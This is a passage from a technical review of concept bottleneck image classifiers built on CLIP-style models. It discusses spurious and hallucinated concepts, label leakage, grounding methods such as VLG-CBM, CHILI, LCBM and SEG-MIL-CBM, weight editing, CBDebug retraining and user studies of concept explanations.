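None of the images contained a fire truck. However, the prompts changed more than one thing, since a peafowl among firemen is probably smaller and in a different setting than a peafowl alone. The classifier also had no bottleneck. The search would be easier for a CBM because each weight already belongs to a named concept, so an auditor could start with the irrelevant concepts that have the largest weights.

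### Comparing subgroups

Real photographs avoid editing traces, but the auditor needs to know the background of each one. On Waterbirds, Păduraru and colleagues found that CLIP classified 84.2% of images correctly on average but only 35.2% in its worst group. Adding background phrases to the text prompts, so that either kind of bird could match any of the backgrounds, raised worst-group accuracy to 50.3% and average accuracy to 86.3%. This supports the view that backgrounds caused much of the original gap. The gap alone wouldn't show this, because birds in an unusual place in a natural dataset might also be smaller, younger or harder to see.

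Small groups limit what a comparison can prove. With 50 photographs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 80%. Some groups may be missing from the test set altogether, and high accuracy in the other groups is no evidence that the model would work on the missing ones. For example, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, labelled 1,568 video clips with reasons for the driver's manoeuvre, but the label for approaching an intersection with a green light occurred only 15 times, spread over three manoeuvres. Setting aside a tenth of the data for testing leaves one or two of those 15 clips in the test set.

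### Weather in driving and scene recognition

Weather concepts matter most for models that work outdoors, and in driving their relevance depends on the output being predicted. Rain is a good reason to keep a longer distance but not to steer left. A model like DCG, which predicts both distance and steering, would need a separate judgement of relevance for each.

Lai and colleagues tested how stable DCG's explanations are by adding random noise to the video frames. With moderate noise, only 33.6% of the top concepts stayed the same. The average steering error rose by a tenth, from 2.34 to 2.57, while the distance error rose by more than a third. Most of the top concepts could therefore change with little effect on the steering error. A passenger told that the car was responding to rain would have little reason to believe it. But the noise didn't resemble weather, so the experiment doesn't establish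 whether descriptions of weather influence the steering.

No published study appears to have changed only the weather in a driving scene and recorded how a concept bottleneck responded. The nearest cases come from object recognition. *Concept Regions Matter* found that CLIP correctly classified only about 30% of cars in water on a dataset that shows objects in unusual settings. When CLIP mistook a car for a ship, the evidence came from the water and the sky. The paper's 20 backgrounds for COVAR include snow and a cloudy blue sky, but they replace the whole setting, so they can't separate the effect of the weather from that of the place.

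### Correcting a concept by hand

A user of a CBM can overwrite a wrong activation to try to improve the label, but this can make the label worse. Suppose the four activations in the street example came from a photograph of a real bus station under a clear sky, so the label "bus station" is correct. If a user notices that the sky isn't overcast and sets the "overcast sky" activation to zero or lower, the label changes to "car park". The correction is justified, but it removes the high activation that the final layer had learned to treat as a sign of a bus station.

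Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) describe this effect of leakage in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, citing earlier work. In their own measurements on a bottleneck for news articles with photographs, the concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more information about the label than the others did. If the same is true of image classifiers, the activations that most need correction may also be the riskiest to correct. The evidence is indirect, because Moreau and colleagues judged how well the model detected concepts using similarity scores from CLIP and a text encoder, not human labels.

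Before letting users correct concept activations, a builder can test how often corrections would make a right prediction wrong. On a sample with human concept labels, the builder can replace each wrong activation with a value typical of the concept's true state, then count how many predictions this fixes and how many it breaks. If it breaks nearly as many as it fixes, the builder shouldn't tell users that correcting concepts will improve the prediction.

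### Whether people notice

No study appears to have directly tested whether people notice a hallucinated or irrelevant concept in an explanation from a VLM-based bottleneck. Experiments on related questions give mixed results.

Some evidence suggests that people can use concepts to catch a model's mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total, one on phishing emails and one on two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts learned from annotated data. Each person classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong. With the emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, though the last two figures don't differ significantly. When the model was wrong, however, 68% of answers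 were correct if people saw the concepts, compared with 55% if they saw only the label. Participants who could change the concepts mainly changed those the model had detected incorrectly.

These conditions were favourable because six concepts are easy to check and none was irrelevant, since Bogani and colleagues had chosen them for being predictive of the classes. From both experiments, they conclude that CBMs help only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively interact with the model. Readers of a Label-free CBM have much more to check, because it has 25 to 35 weights per class.

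Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found less benefit in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In their study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin lesions and 104 others played blackjack. Concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the trust was misplaced. Of the 52 blackjack players who could change concepts, 29 never did.

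People may do better when someone asks them to look for unwanted concepts. Furby and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which participants chose concepts to remove from models that had learned a misleading correlation. Removing those concepts worked better than removing random ones and almost as well as retraining on new data. Repair methods that use feedback from users, as in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, depend on people's ability to identify unwanted concepts. But the participants in these experiments knew that something was wrong, which an ordinary user wouldn't.

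*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a study in which 200 participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to recommend. Only one of two groups was told that the classifier might use spurious signals. The explanation methods included TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a named concept. As the title indicates, such explanations may fail to reveal a spurious correlation when the user doesn't already know what to look for. TCAV explains ordinary networks after training, so the result may not apply to bottlenecks, where the concepts are part of the calculation.

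A plausible list of concepts can also lead people to trust a model without good reason. In *Clarity* (2026), participants saw only the concepts and their contributions when judging whether the model's classification was right. They trusted models whose concepts were coherent and matched their intuitions. This is a concern when using CLIP scores, because CLIP tends to hallucinate concepts that usually accompany an object.

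## Tying concept scores to image regions

CLIP scores a concept against the image as a whole, so it can score "tail" high on a cat whose tail is hidden. Grounding ties a concept's activation to the region where the concept is visible, so a concept without such a region should stay inactive. Researchers have applied grounding to the labels that train the concept layer, to the CLIP score itself and to the design of the concept layer. Most of their methods locate concepts more accurately, but there is much less evidence that they stop a model from activating concepts that aren't in the image.

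### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from the object detector Grounding DINO instead of CLIP. Srivastava and colleagues build it as follows:

1. A language model lists candidate phrases for each class, using the same approach as Label-free CBM.
2. For each training image, the detector receives the phrases of that image's own class. It returns boxes, each with a phrase and a confidence.
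3. The method drops every box whose confidence isn't above a threshold $T$, set to 0.15.
4. It deletes any phrase that has no box left in any image.
5. A linear concept layer on a fixed backbone learns to predict the remaining labels. Srivastava and colleagues rescale the loss because positive labels are rare.
6. A sparse final layer learns the classes from the standardised concept scores.

If $S_y$ is the phrase list of class $y$, the label of phrase $j$ on an image $x$ of that class is

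$$o_j(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j \in S_y \text{ and some box for } j \text{ has confidence above } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method also trains the layer on images cropped to one randomly chosen box, with the label changed to that box's phrase. A crop of a black wing doesn't show the lake behind the bird, so the layer can't use the lake to predict "black wing". But the crop may also show other listed concepts, such as white stripes on the wing, and a label for one phrase alone would count these as absent.

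Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's boxes with the human attribute labels for birds. At the threshold they used, the average recall was 0.97 and the average precision 0.72, so more than a quarter of the positive labels for a typical attribute were wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.87 and left precision at about 0.71, so the detector's confidence hardly distinguished right boxes from wrong ones in this range.

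Even so, VLG-CBM's bird concepts are less mixed up with one another than those of other VLM-based models, and Debole and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the detector's labels.

The deletion step is a weak filter for non-visual phrases. "Vacation" and "used for grazing animals" both stayed in the scene model's vocabulary. One false box is enough to keep a phrase. If the detector draws a false box in one image in a thousand and the class has 5,000 images, the phrase stays with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or 99.3%. Requiring boxes in a minimum share of the class's images would be stricter.

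VLG-CBM's explanations are easier to check against a photograph. On birds, 0.56% of its top-five contributions came from the absence of a concept ("NOT a rosy breast"), compared with 23.10% for Label-free CBM.

### Querying only the image's own class

The formula for $o_j(x)$ contains the class $y$, so the concept labels depend on the answer the model is supposed to predict. This causes leakage even if the detector makes no mistakes.

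Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of bus stations and 100 of car parks, and the sky is overcast in half of each. Whether the sky is overcast then carries no information about the class. But if "overcast sky" is listed as a concept only for bus stations, the detector never checks the car park photographs for it.

| Photographs | Number | Truly overcast | Label for "overcast sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
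| Bus station, grey sky | 50 | yes | 1 |
| Bus station, clear sky | 50 | no | 0 |
| Car park, grey sky | 50 | yes | 0 |
| Car park, clear sky | 50 | no | 0 |

Every photograph labelled positive for "overcast sky" shows a bus station. The label carries 0.31 bits of information about the class, while whether the sky is actually overcast carries none. A concept layer that fits these labels has to learn "overcast sky at a bus station", so it should stay inactive for a grey sky over a car park. In terms of the gradient derivation by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the label errors correlate with any feature that detects parked cars, because they all occur in photographs of car parks.

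Meaningless phrases can identify a class just as well. Suppose the detector draws a box for the string "yeoxs" on a random half of the images it receives, and only one class has the string on its concept list. The best prediction for "yeoxs" is then 0.5 on images of that class and 0 on all others, which identifies the class perfectly.

De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random words. VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction, and its accuracy hardly depended on whether the concepts were real or random. They then had every image labelled for every phrase, regardless of the image's class. Accuracy fell substantially with both real concepts and random words, and real concepts did slightly better when the model could use only a few.

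This result undermines a common defence of VLG-CBM, that it stays accurate with very few concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues compared it with a layer of random directions, which loses accuracy when there are few concepts. Random words put through VLG-CBM's labelling are a harder baseline to beat, because each word can become a detector for its class.

How much a vocabulary leaks in this way probably depends on how many classes share each phrase, since a phrase on every class's list can't reveal the class. This would fit the tests by Debole and colleagues, in which VLG-CBM leaked little on birds, where many of the expert attributes apply to dozens of species. But it leaked heavily on faces, where "gray hair" and "pale skin" were among its most mixed scores, so the lists can't be the only cause.

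The remedy is to query every phrase on every image, but with 200 classes and ten phrases per class, none of them shared, this takes 200 times as many queries as querying each phrase only on its own class. A compromise that needs fewer queries would be to query each phrase on its own classes and on a random sample of images from the others, and leave the remaining labels blank instead of setting them to zero. A builder who keeps the original procedure should at least repeat the labelling with random words and compare the accuracy.

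### Splitting the CLIP score by attention head

Kazmierczak and colleagues try to correct the CLIP score without retraining. Their method, CHILI, splits the score into a part from the object and a part from its context, and keeps only the object part.

The method needs a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. Such an encoder cuts the image into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from the patches into a summary of the image. Because the summary is a sum of what the heads add to it, the score for phrase $t$ can be written as

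$$s(x,t) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h}(t) + \epsilon,$$

where $A_{i,l,h}(t)$ is the amount that head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from patch $i$. The remainder $\epsilon$ collects the other parts of the network. For each head, the values $A_{i,l,h}$ form a map over the image.

CHILI first passes each map through a median filter, which replaces every value with the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated patches with extreme values. Transformers tend to store information about the whole image in such patches, so their position means little.

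Next, each head receives a weight. Kazmierczak and colleagues take training images with known masks for a visible concept. They mark the patches where a head's filtered map is above its own average, and compare the marked area with the mask $G$. The measure is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. The weight is

$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big],$$

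where $\alpha$ is a constant and the average runs over the images. A head that never overlaps with the masks gets a weight of zero. Writing $\tilde{A}$ for the filtered maps, the new concept score is

$$s_{\text{object}}(x,t) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} w_{l,h} \sum_{i} \tilde{A}_{i,l,h}(t).$$

Kazmierczak and colleagues repeated their comparison of images of the same class with and without a visible part, and used the new scores in a CBM.

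| Measure | MonuMAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the concept, full score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| AUROC for the concept, object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| Class accuracy, full score | 74.67% | 73.55% | 65.05% |
| Class accuracy, object part | 74.34% | 72.80% | 64.90% |

The object part of the score does better than the full score on all three datasets, but it is still close to chance. On ImageNet, an image with the part visible scores higher than one without it about six times out of ten. On birds, CHILI performs about the same as an earlier method that also identifies the heads responsible for hallucinations (0.533 against 0.532). A CBM built on these scores will still often report a tail that is out of view.

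The formula suggests why. Each head's weight is the same for every image and phrase, and the sum still runs over all patches, including the background. If a useful head responds to the cat's body when the phrase is "tail", CHILI keeps that response whether or not the tail is visible. The masks also come only from concepts that are present, so the weighting uses no examples of absent concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplify by ignoring the effect of earlier layers on later ones and assuming that each head has a single function.

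CHILI does somewhat better at locating visible concepts. Summed over the heads, its maps overlapped with the masks of ImageNet concepts at an average IoU of 47.7%, compared with 46.2% for the full score's maps. For whole objects, the averages were 60.2% and 57.1%. The maps show roughly which area produced a score, so they can help a reader notice when an activation for "tail" comes from the cat's face. But every score has a map, so having one is not evidence that the concept is in the image.

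Accuracy drops by only 0.15 to 0.75 points. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the method removing useful context, and the negligible drop on birds to the object mattering most in that dataset. A simpler reading is that the scores keep most of their information about the class, which would fit the weak detection results.

### Training the concept layer to use the right patches

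VLG-CBM uses a detector's boxes to decide concept labels, but its concept layer receives features of the whole image, so a lake behind the bird can still help it predict "black wing". The crops make this less likely but don't rule it out. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes location in the loss.

Their model, LCBM, has a vocabulary of attributes combined with parts, such as "barred black feather". It compares two maps for each concept. The influence map shows how much each patch affects the concept score, according to the gradient. The target map shows where the concept ought to be, and the model learns it from prototypes, one vector for each concept. The training procedure has three main steps:

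1. CLIP scores every image patch separately against every phrase. For each patch, the method keeps only the few concepts with the highest scores.
2. The prototypes of these concepts have to predict the image's class, weighted by their similarity to the patch. This pushes each prototype towards the visual features of patches that CLIP associates with its concept.
3. The similarity between a concept's prototype and each patch gives the target map, and a loss penalises the difference between the two maps.

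The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V_j \,\Vert\, M_j\big),$$

where $V_j$ is the influence map of concept $j$, $M_j$ is its target map and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the prototypes' classification loss. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions are apart. A softmax turns both maps into shares that add up to one, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ compares where the evidence lies and ignores how much of it there is. No term in the objective directly states that a concept is absent.

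Jeon and colleagues measured localisation on birds, ImageNet animals, cars and skin diseases. They used GradCAM, a gradient-based method, to highlight the most influential area for a concept, then compared that area with hand-drawn annotations. The table gives three percentages for each model: how often the area contained the annotated point, its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box, and the share of the box it covered.

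| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.3 / 28.3 / 37.6 | 53.8 / 22.7 / 30.6 | 72.4 / 29.7 / 51.2 |
| Animals | 56.9 / 26.3 / 40.8 | 54.8 / 23.8 / 40.5 | 82.4 / 28.6 / 70.1 |
| Cars | 38.3 / 18.2 / 26.8 | 20.9 / 11.7 / 16.1 | 71.6 / 30.4 / 53.2 |
| Skin diseases | 86.6 / 35.3 / 46.0 | 64.8 / 22.1 / 26.5 | 84.6 / 36.9 / 49.9 |

VLG-CBM localises worse than Label-free CBM on every dataset, although, of the two, only VLG-CBM is trained with boxes. LCBM does much better on cars. On birds and animals, part of LCBM's advantage probably comes from highlighting a larger area, since this raises the first and third measures but not necessarily the IoU. For an image with the average values for animals, LCBM's highlighted area would be about twice the size of the annotated box, and Label-free CBM's would be about the same size.

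Hiding a part tests this more directly. When Jeon and colleagues blanked out the annotated box in bird images, the concept score (after a sigmoid) kept 79% of its value in LCBM, 87% in Label-free CBM and 90% in VLG-CBM. LCBM depends more on the right region than the other two, but it still keeps most of its score. Jeon and colleagues didn't blank out an unrelated region for comparison, a control that Raman and colleagues' masking tests on birds showed to be essential.

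They also used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts with the largest contributions were in the image. On birds, it confirmed 76.6% of them for LCBM, 72.8% for LaBo, 68.2% for VLG-CBM and 44.7% for Label-free CBM. On cars, VLG-CBM scored higher than LCBM (68.9% vs. 65.5%). Even in the best case, nearly a quarter of the leading concepts weren't visible according to GPT-4o, which can be wrong about fine details. LCBM's classification accuracy stayed within about two points of VLG-CBM's on all four datasets.

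Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that LCBM inherits CLIP's biases, because CLIP selects the candidate concepts for each patch. Scoring patches separately removes the context outside each patch, which should prevent some hallucinations but also makes concepts harder for CLIP to identify. For example, a small patch of brown feathers may not show whether it belongs to a wing or a back. On birds, LCBM covered about 44% of the annotated boxes with patches 32 pixels wide and about 50% with patches 56 pixels wide.

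### Locality with human concept labels

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the concept maps part of the prediction. A small convolutional layer turns the backbone's features at each position into a value for each concept, which gives one map per concept. A cross-attention module combines these maps with the usual similarity between the image and the concepts to produce the concept score. Summing the maps, weighted by the final layer's weights, gives a map for the class.

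The loss is a weighted sum of four terms. The first rewards correct class labels and the second rewards correct concepts. The third penalises the entropy of the maps, which pushes the model to concentrate its evidence. The fourth, which is optional, makes the concept scores of similar images more alike, but Zhang and colleagues left it out by default because it made the results less stable. No term uses masks, so any localisation has to come indirectly from the second and third terms.

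The second term uses true concept labels for the training images, which VLM-based bottlenecks usually don't have. A builder would have to collect these labels or use ones generated by a VLM. If the labels came from a VLM, the maps would explain its errors as well as its correct answers.

On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten classes with 18 attributes and a mask for each, SL-CBM got 90.2% of the concepts right, compared with 85.7% for CSS, another bottleneck based on CLIP. SL-CBM's average IoU with the concept masks was 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% for CSS. It was ahead only on a variant that divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone (44.6% against 39.3%), which favours small maps. These figures are also weighted by each model's classification accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that SL-CBM surpasses the other models in locality, but the result depends on which measure is used.

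When Zhang and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true ones on the bird dataset, classification errors fell for SL-CBM and rose for CSS and post-hoc CBM. They attribute the difference to locality, but the concept labels may matter just as much, since a final layer trained on accurate concept scores should respond well to accurate replacements.

The design of Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, separates these two influences better. It also uses human labels for 312 bird attributes, but it assigns 293 of them to one of 12 body parts in advance. Each part has a query that gathers features from the patches, with attention scores of

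$$\frac{q_p \cdot k_n}{\sqrt{d}} + \log g_n - \frac{\lVert \phi_n - \mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The first term compares part $p$'s query with patch $n$. The second suppresses patches that a separate gate $g_n$ assigns to the background, and the third favours patches whose position $\phi_n$ is near the part's expected position $\mu_p$. The score for "black wing" can then depend only on what the wing query has gathered.

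This structure alone didn't align the queries with the right parts. Ramachandram added a loss that pulls each query towards hand-marked positions, and varied how many images had these marks. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases where the strongest patch is within one patch of the marked part.

| Images with marked parts | Pointing accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| about 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
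| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

About 27 marked images provide most of the benefit, so this method needs the least human annotation of the effective grounding methods. But better localization hardly improved concept prediction. Compared with no marking, full marking raised pointing accuracy by 62 points, while the average concept AUROC rose only from 0.733 to 0.757. A model can predict many of a bird's attributes from the wrong part of its body, and it can still make mistakes when it uses the right part.

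Grounding also did not prevent leakage. When the concept layer and the final layer were trained together, the model reached 89.0% accuracy. When the final layer had to learn from fixed concept scores, accuracy fell to 77.1%, and the class information in the scores fell by about half. Ramachandram concludes that joint training encodes class information in the exact size of the scores. Grounding is also limited because the backbone is a transformer, so the feature of a wing patch already contains information from other patches. The fixed assignment restricts which features a concept can use, but not which pixels influenced those features.

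### Classifying segments

Cutting the image into pieces before the backbone processes it avoids this mixing. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) does this with the model SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP selects the phrases that best match the whole image, Grounding DINO draws boxes for them, and SAM, a segmentation model, turns each box into a mask. The method removes masks that are too small or too large and merges those that overlap heavily. The backbone then processes each masked segment as a separate image.

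For segment $i$, the concept layer produces activations $a_{ij}$. Leaving out an optional correction for the segment's size, the total for class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = \sum_i \alpha_{ik}\Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_{ij}\Big),$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_{ik}$ add up to one over the segments. The contribution of concept $j$ in segment $i$ is therefore $\alpha_{ik}\,w_{kj}\,a_{ij}$, and an explanation can list concepts together with the places where they counted. Training combines the classification loss with a loss that aligns each segment's activations with CLIP's scores for that segment. CLIP thus still supplies the meaning of the concepts.

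Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds, where the background misleads a classifier about some of the birds.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8% | 54.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6% | 57.9% |
| SALF-CBM, which produces concept maps | 78.9% | 65.1% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| Training on the worst group (Sagawa and colleagues) | 96.0% | 86.0% |

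The SALF-CBM figure comes from Eisenberg and colleagues' own version of the method, since the full training code wasn't public. Using segments improves on the other bottlenecks here, but Kim and colleagues reached 83.2% without segmentation, using a filtered vocabulary and LLaVA's labels. The set-ups differ, so that figure is only roughly comparable with the segment-based result.

Further tests measured how much of the gain comes from the segments. With a different backbone, the full model reached 71.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 68.7% for a model that received the whole image as a single segment. The difference is about twice the variation between training runs. Replacing the attention weights with an equal average over segments lowered accuracy to 66.5%. Removing the loss that ties activations to CLIP's concepts made no measurable difference (72.0%), so the robustness doesn't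 depend on the concepts having the right names.

The trained model still used the background. On 1,000 test images, its worst-group accuracy was 70.5% with all segments. This rose to 78.1% when Eisenberg and colleagues kept only the pixels inside the masks and combined them into a single image, and fell to 30.3% when they kept only the pixels outside the masks. They acknowledge that if a mask includes both the bird and the water around it, the later steps can't separate them.

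The explanations identify the right region more reliably than the right concept. On bird images, keeping only the segment with the largest contribution preserved 90.5% of predictions, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. Ranking segments by attention weight, without using any concepts, also gave 90.5%. To test the concepts, Eisenberg and colleagues matched the model's phrases to human-labeled bird attributes and ranked the attributes by contribution. On average, people had marked 26% of the top five attributes for that photograph, compared with 10% for a random ranking. When the researchers limited the model to about five active concepts overall, its accuracy on the 200 species fell close to chance.

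### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what a builder has to supply and in how much they change an existing model.

| Method | Needed besides class labels | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | A detector that works on the images in question | New training labels |
| CHILI | Masks for some concepts, and CLIP with a transformer encoder | New concept scores, no retraining of the encoder |
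| LCBM | A vocabulary of visible parts and attributes | New loss, retrained backbone |
| SL-CBM | Concept labels for the training images | New concept layer |
| Ramachandram's part queries | Concept labels, a part for each concept and a few dozen marked images | New concept layer |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | A detector and a segmentation model, also for every new image | New inputs and new concept layer |

Detector labels are a reasonable start for a natural-object classifier that has no concept labels, as long as the builder also queries each phrase on images of other classes. The builder should first compare a sample of boxes with human judgements, because Grounding DINO did badly on synthetic shapes and faces. Segments offer more protection if the main risk is a background that occupies its own part of the picture. They are less suitable where speed matters, because each new image has to go through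 three large models before classification.

Where people can label concepts, Ramachandram's results suggest that marking parts is worth a little extra effort. His design suits images of a single bird, face or car in a standard view. A fixed expected position for each part makes little sense in street scenes with many objects. CHILI is mainly an option for someone who has to keep an existing CLIP-based bottleneck and wants maps to inspect, and it shouldn't be considered a fix for hallucinations.

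The usual localisation scores aren't enough to accept any of these methods. They measure whether the evidence lies in the right place in images that contain the concept, but a hallucination occurs when the concept is absent. The builder also needs to compare images with and without the concept within the same class. Only Kazmierczak and colleagues made this comparison for their own repair.

### Weather, lighting and other concepts without a region

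A box around the sky doesn't show whether the concept "overcast sky" applies. A detector that responds mainly to the word "sky" could return much the same box on a clear day, so the label would be wrong even though its location is right. "Fog", "evening light" and "bad weather" have no natural box. For these, the detector may find nothing, and VLG-CBM then deletes the phrase, or it may draw a box around the whole image, so that cropping removes no context.

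The other designs have similar difficulties. SEG-MIL-CBM discards very large masks. *From Segments to Concepts* (2025), its first version, sets the limit at half the image, so a sky that fills most of a photograph would be removed before classification. LCBM would have to recognise the weather from separate patches, and a patch of grey sky can look like a patch of concrete. For size and shape, which describe the whole bird, Ramachandram reserves a separate query with no expected position. A similar query could handle weather, but it would have to include the background that his gate suppresses.

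For these concepts, it makes more sense to score the whole image and check the scores against human labels, using images that include both grey and clear skies in every class. Weather records could supply some of the labels for outdoor photographs with a known time and place. Grounding can establish that a lake or a grey sky is in the picture, but the final layer will still give that concept weight if it predicts the class.

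## Removing spurious concepts and retraining the model

When the final layer relies on a spurious concept such as "lake" or "grey sky", a developer can set that concept's weight to zero. The edit takes seconds and needs no new images. But other concepts often carry the same information, so the model can keep making the same mistakes through them.

### Setting a weight to zero

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this edit for post-hoc CBM and tested it on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by what else appears in them. In each of ten scenarios, one class appeared with the same concept in every training photograph but without it in the test photographs. For example, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog. The edit sets the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" only, so "dog" can still count as evidence for other classes.

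Zeroing a large positive weight leaves the class at a disadvantage against classes that keep all their weights. A second version of the edit therefore enlarges the remaining positive weights:

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\tilde{P}}\rVert_1}\right),$$

where $w_P$ contains the removed weights and $w_{\tilde{P}}$ the remaining ones. If a class has weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and loses the first, the other two grow by a factor of 2.5, to 1.0 and 0.5.

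Zeroing alone raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and zeroing with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. More than half of the gain from editing therefore came from rescaling, which restored the balance between classes. Fine-tuning on photographs from the test conditions reached 85.9%.

The builder also has to know which concept to remove. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, without telling them what the shortcut was. In nine scenarios, they removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 60.4%. These accuracies cover only photographs of the affected class, so they don't measure whether the edited model began to mislabel other photographs as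 that class.

Editing works less well if the classifier can get the same information another way. The hybrid version of Post-hoc CBM adds a second classifier on the backbone's features to recover lost accuracy. In the ten scenarios, zeroing with rescaling gained 9.3 points in the ordinary version and 5.8 in the hybrid, whose second classifier can still detect the dog.

Other concepts can provide such a route too. In this invented example, a model distinguishes bus stations from car parks. In training, 95% of the bus stations were photographed in the rain and 95% of the car parks on dry days. The model has three concepts, each with an activation of 1 or -1:

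- "Wet road" is active on 90% of rainy photographs and 10% of dry ones.
- "Umbrella" is active on 80% of rainy photographs and 20% of dry ones.
- "Passenger shelter" is active on 70% of bus stations and 30% of car parks, whatever the weather.

If the two classes are the same size and the concepts have no other relations between them, a logistic classifier learns the weights in the first row of the table and predicts "bus station" when the total is positive.

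| Model | Wet road | Umbrella | Passenger shelter | Accuracy overall | Accuracy, bus stations on dry days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 87% | 20% |
| "Wet road" set to zero | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 77% | 20% |
| The same, then retrained | 0 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 77% | 20% |
| Both weather concepts set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

Removing "wet road" lowers overall accuracy by ten points and does not improve recognition of bus stations on dry days, because "umbrella" now outweighs the shelter concept. Retraining on the same photographs increases the weight of "umbrella" further. Only removing both concepts improves recognition, and a real vocabulary may contain dozens of concepts that indicate the weather.

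### How CBDebug uses flagged concepts

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, ICLR 2026) introduces CBDebug, a method that uses the removed concepts to change the training data as well. It starts from a trained bottleneck and a list of concepts flagged as spurious, then removes these concepts and retrains in three steps.

The bottleneck computes the activations of the flagged concepts on every training image. These activations, written $v_i$ for image $i$, serve as labels for the spurious attribute, so nobody has to label each photograph's background by hand.

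**Reweight.** The method makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels $y_i$, which breaks any link between them and the flagged concepts. A second classifier, $\eta$, learns to estimate the probability that a pair $(y_i, v_i)$ came from the shuffled copy. Each image then gets the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

If $\eta$ is accurate, this equals $p(y_i)\,p(v_i)/p(y_i,v_i)$, which is large for combinations that occur less often than they would if class and concept were unrelated. In the invented example, with both weather concepts flagged, a bus station with neither a wet road nor an umbrella gets a weight of 6.7, and one with both gets 0.54. A classifier trained on the reweighted photographs would rely only on the shelter.

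A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also augments the data. It blends a picture of a flagged concept into images with low weights. For instance, it may mix an image of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird over water while keeping the label "waterbird". In a text-based bottleneck, the original photograph makes up 75% of the blend.

The flagged concepts have to cover the shortcut well. If a user flags only "wet road" in the invented example, "umbrella" is still active on 70% of the reweighted bus station images and 30% of the reweighted car park images, so it is as informative as the shelter.

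Weights based on real activations are also less extreme than they should be. On Waterbirds, the weights from one user's flags averaged 7.1 for waterbirds on land, 0.6 for waterbirds on water, 1.1 for landbirds on land and 2.9 for landbirds on water. Before reweighting, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds were on land. Multiplying the group sizes by the average weights changes these shares to about 39% and 88%, so the link between bird and background became much weaker but didn't disappear.

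### Who flags the concepts

Six computer science graduate students flagged concepts in a post-hoc CBM built on CLIP, which presents its concepts as text, and in PIP-Net, which presents its concepts as typical image patches that it has learned. For the text concepts, the students were asked to mark any that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal for the prediction" and were told that the vocabulary contained some potentially spurious candidates.

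GPT-3.5-turbo also flagged the text concepts, using the stricter rule described earlier, which counts only the object's physical or anatomical attributes as relevant. Each prompt named the task, such as distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds.

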